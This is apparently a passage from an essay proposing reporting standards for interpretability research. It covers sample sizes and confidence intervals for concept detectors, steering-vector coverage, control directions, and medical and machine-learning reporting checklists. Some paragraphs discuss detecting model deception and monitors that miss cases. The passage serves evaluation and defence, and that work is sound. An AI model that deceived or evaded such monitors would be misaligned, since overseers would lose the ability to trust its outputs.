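Each rate needs the counts behind it and a 95% interval. Suppose a detector catches all 50 examples of a concept. If its true miss rate is p, and the examples are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

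p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

so the test can't rule out a true miss rate of about 6%. Ruling out anything above 1% would take 299 examples without a miss. Fifty paraphrases of the same five texts would count for much less than 50 examples.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. Gao shows that researchers need at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5%, and the formula gives 29 cases for a limit of 10%. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 harmless cases for setting the threshold, so Gao set no threshold there rather than report a perfect false positive rate for a monitor that never raised an alarm. Gao's 38 undetected cases are also a small sample, compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8%.

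### Measuring concept coverage

Concept coverage is

C = (number of sampled concepts with a score of at least t) / (number of sampled concepts)

where t is a pass mark that the researchers fix before they see any scores. Suppose they draw 500 concepts at random from a public list and 140 pass. Coverage is 28%, and the 95% interval is approximately

0.28 ± 1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 / 500)

or 24% to 32%. If the paper showed only the 50 best concepts, all of them would pass and the method would seem to have 100% coverage. Every score in that paper could be correct.

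The interval reflects only random variation in which concepts were drawn from this particular list. For example, the feature labels in *AXBENCH* make a usable list, but a 28% rate on those labels doesn't imply a 28% rate on the things users ask for. Coverage also depends on the mix of common and rare concepts. If a method works on 60% of common concepts and 10% of rare ones, its coverage is 55% on a list where nine in ten concepts are common and 35% on a list where half are. Researchers should therefore sample common and rare concepts separately and report both figures.

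The number of test prompts per concept can strongly affect how many concepts a method seems to cover. Suppose a steering vector passes if it works on at least 80% of prompts, and the method's true success rate is 60% for every concept. With five prompts per concept, each vector has a 34% chance of passing by luck, so the method would seem to cover about a third of concepts. With 50 prompts, the chance is 0.2%. A paper should state the number of prompts and use enough of them to distinguish vectors that meet the threshold from those that fall just short.

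Testing every sampled concept is the most expensive part of the standard, and no shortcut has been proven. Braun and colleagues found that a measure of how well the training examples separate helped predict steering on 36 datasets. But *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found almost no relation between separation and success across 50 behaviours (R² = 0.002, meaning separation explained 0.2% of the variation). Researchers can sample 100 concepts instead of 500 for a fifth of the cost, but the interval around 28% then widens to between 19% and 37%.

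### The rest of the list

| What to report | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The worst concepts, by name and score | Coverage alone doesn't show which kinds of concept fail | None once the team has measured coverage |
| The share of anti-steerable inputs for each concept | Gains on some inputs can hide losses on others | None, since the scores already exist |
| Results for control directions | An unrelated vector may have the same effect | At least 19 extra vectors for a test at the 5% level |
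| A baseline: a prompt for steering, a linear probe for SAE detectors | A simpler method may do as well | Some computing, and time to tune the baseline properly |
| The number of layers, strengths, tokens and recipes tried, and how the team chose among them | The best of many settings looks better than it is | A log kept during the project |

The share of anti-steerable inputs matters most when steering is supposed to make a model safer. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* warns that unvalidated vectors could cause the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Papers should also give the share of answers that changed for the worse, because even a tiny drop in score makes an input anti-steerable.

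Nineteen controls is the minimum for reaching a p-value of 0.05, because the p-value is 1/(k + 1) when the real vector beats all k controls. Stricter tests need more controls. Luo and colleagues began with 100 directions in each of three families, but after correcting for three tests, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, which was above their limit of 0.01. They therefore increased the number to 320. They also ask papers to publish how closely the controls align with the real vector. A team that measures coverage on 100 concepts already has 99 other vectors to use as controls for each concept, so it only needs to do the extra steering runs.

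Papers should report the range of steering strengths tested and the lengths of the vectors. A longer vector could seem to steer better at the same nominal strength, so Tan and colleagues rescaled vectors from different versions of a dataset to the same length.

### What existing standards require

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a 30-item reporting checklist for studies of medical tests, is the closest model for detectors. Researchers have to state whether their patients were a random, consecutive or convenience sample, and whether they fixed the cut-off for a positive result in advance. They have to explain how they handled unclear results and include a table of test results against patients' true condition, from which readers can calculate both error rates. They also have to list the other diagnoses among patients without the condition, so readers can see whether the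 test was tried on anything like hard negatives. The checklist has no equivalent of concept coverage, since each test targets a particular condition. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) added or changed 18 items, including ones on datasets and algorithmic bias.

For concept coverage, a better template is *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a 32-item checklist for science that uses a machine learning model's performance as evidence. Researchers using it report which population a claim is about, what list they drew the sample from, and why that sample represents the population. They also report baselines, tuning, uncertainty and the settings in which they would not expect their findings to hold. Kapoor and colleagues exclude typical papers on machine learning methods, because the claim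 in those papers is often just about the model's performance. But "this works for any concept" is a claim about a population of concepts, so the items on populations and sampling apply to it.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rejects papers that omit its checklist. Its questions cover whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match how far the results can be expected to generalise, error bars, how the researchers chose their settings, and whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments did, for example on failed runs. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. No question covers how many concepts failed. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* and the *Reproducibility Checklist* from NAACL, a language processing conference, go further on tuning by requesting the range of settings and the exact number of training and evaluation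 runs.

Preregistration, in which researchers file their plan before they see results, would stop them from choosing the concepts or the threshold for success afterwards. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) propose two steps in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. Before training, researchers record their question, data, measures, thresholds and baselines. Before the final test, they record the finished model, any changes of plan and whether they have already looked at the test data. For a steering paper, researchers would record the list of concepts in the first step and the chosen layer and strength in the second.

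Hofman and colleagues tried a preregistration form with six PhD students who had to predict depression in teenagers. Five saw clear value in it, and one student kept to the registered method for filling in missing data despite later preferring another. But when asked what they would do about a disappointing test result, three described steps that would reuse the test data. A form is therefore not enough if researchers don't understand its purpose.

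Reporting checklists have had modest effects in medicine. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which the 2003 version of their list raised the number of reported items by only 1.4 on average. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. The results at NeurIPS look better. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the share of submitted papers that came with code and data rose from about half in 2018 to more than 75% in 2019, after the conference introduced a checklist. Other things may also have changed that year, but reviewers can easily see whether a paper includes code, and they could check a coverage figure and a table of failures almost as easily.

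### Proposals for interpretability

Lan and colleagues make recommendations similar to several of these items. They recommend testing on random or complete sets of data and reporting negative cases, to prevent cherry-picking. They also want researchers to run their methods on null baselines, such as random models, and to check how many true cases an SAE feature catches and whether absorption explains its misses. They deliberately don't specify sample sizes, pass marks or other details. Their main proposal is a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually turn them into agreed guidelines.

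Other proposals deal with what an experiment proves. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, and if so to name the strategy behind it, list its assumptions, test or challenge them, and explain what would follow if they failed. They report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and similar details, which can't show what the main text contains. A smaller audit that searched the main texts provides better evidence. It found no such section in any of the ten papers, though Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves and only one person coded them.

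*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It proposes that researchers state exactly what they are trying to explain, report the remaining error and uncertainty, and compare their results with those from an alternative such as a randomised network. For steering, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends checking that steering doesn't damage tasks the model already does well, plotting how often the model gives each answer before and after steering, and measuring whether the vector points towards a particular answer label. These checks could have caught the vectors in the forty datasets that partly pushed the model towards "B" or "Yes".

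Researchers also need somewhere to publish failures. NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) list "Negative Results" as a type of contribution, so researchers who find low coverage can submit their study under that category.

### Objections to a standard

Nobody can list every concept, so a paper can only measure coverage of a stated list. Testing a second list, compiled in another way, would show how much the measured coverage depends on the list. For instance, a team could use one list of SAE labels and another of topics from real user requests. If coverage were 28% on one and 60% on the other, readers would know that neither figure holds for concepts in general. Researchers who can't name a suitable list can still claim success on the concepts they tested.

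Uncertain labels are a more serious problem, particularly for deception. If 5% of the examples labeled deceptive are actually honest, a perfect detector will appear to miss 5%. Researchers can have two people label the examples and report the results with and without the disputed ones. Suppose a detector misses 12 of 100 positives, and the annotators disagree about ten of the 100, including seven of the misses. The miss rate is 12% with the disputed cases and 5 out of 90, or about 6%, without them. This doesn't help when annotators agree but are wrong, as they may be about whether a model believes what it writes. Where that is a risk, the paper should describe its figure as agreement with the labels, not as the share of lies caught.

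Any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary, and the choice can greatly affect the results. Hofman and colleagues describe a study of social media sharing in which a model predicted almost perfectly whether a post would be shared at least ten times, largely because few posts are. A model that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. Fixing the pass mark in advance prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering one, but they may still choose a poor one. They should therefore publish every concept's score, so that readers who need a higher standard can recount how many concepts pass.

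Small groups may lack the resources to test hundreds of concepts. A group that tests 20 random concepts and sees 12 pass can report coverage of 60%, with an interval of roughly 39% to 81%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is more informative than reporting 12 successes without mentioning the other eight concepts. The group can also make a narrower claim, which requires no extra experiments. Language models may also reduce the work of completing checklists. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a NeurIPS trial of one such assistant, though a tool like this can't supply the resources for experiments.

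Some researchers object to the growth of such rules. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, criticises the "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS checklist, which had a single line on error bars in 2021 and longer rules from 2023. He accepts that it is worth checking whether a result is stable across reruns of an algorithm. Lin and Liu acknowledge a related risk, that authors will fill required sections with boilerplate. Both concerns are good reasons to keep a standard short and to ask for counts before statistical tests. A count such as "140 of 500" is hard to turn into boilerplate, and a reader can calculate a confidence interval from it.

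### A minimum version

A small team could meet a basic standard with one page and one data file. Before testing, it would write a dated note listing the source of its concept list, a random sample of at least 20 concepts, the pass mark and the number of test examples per concept. After testing, the team would publish the score of every sampled concept, including the failures, the result of one simple baseline on the same examples, and the number of settings it had tried.

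For a detector, the file would also list the number of positives, misses, negatives and false alarms for each concept, using one fixed threshold on familiar data and at least one other kind. For steering, it would list the share of inputs pushed the wrong way and the effect of vectors built for other concepts in the sample. Larger samples, more control directions and a second annotator could be required only of papers that claim a method works for any concept or recommend it for safety.

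The abstract of such a paper might then state that steering vectors passed on 28 of 100 concepts drawn at random from a public list, while a one-sentence prompt passed on 71. It might add that steering backfired on 15% of inputs even for the 28 concepts where the vectors passed.
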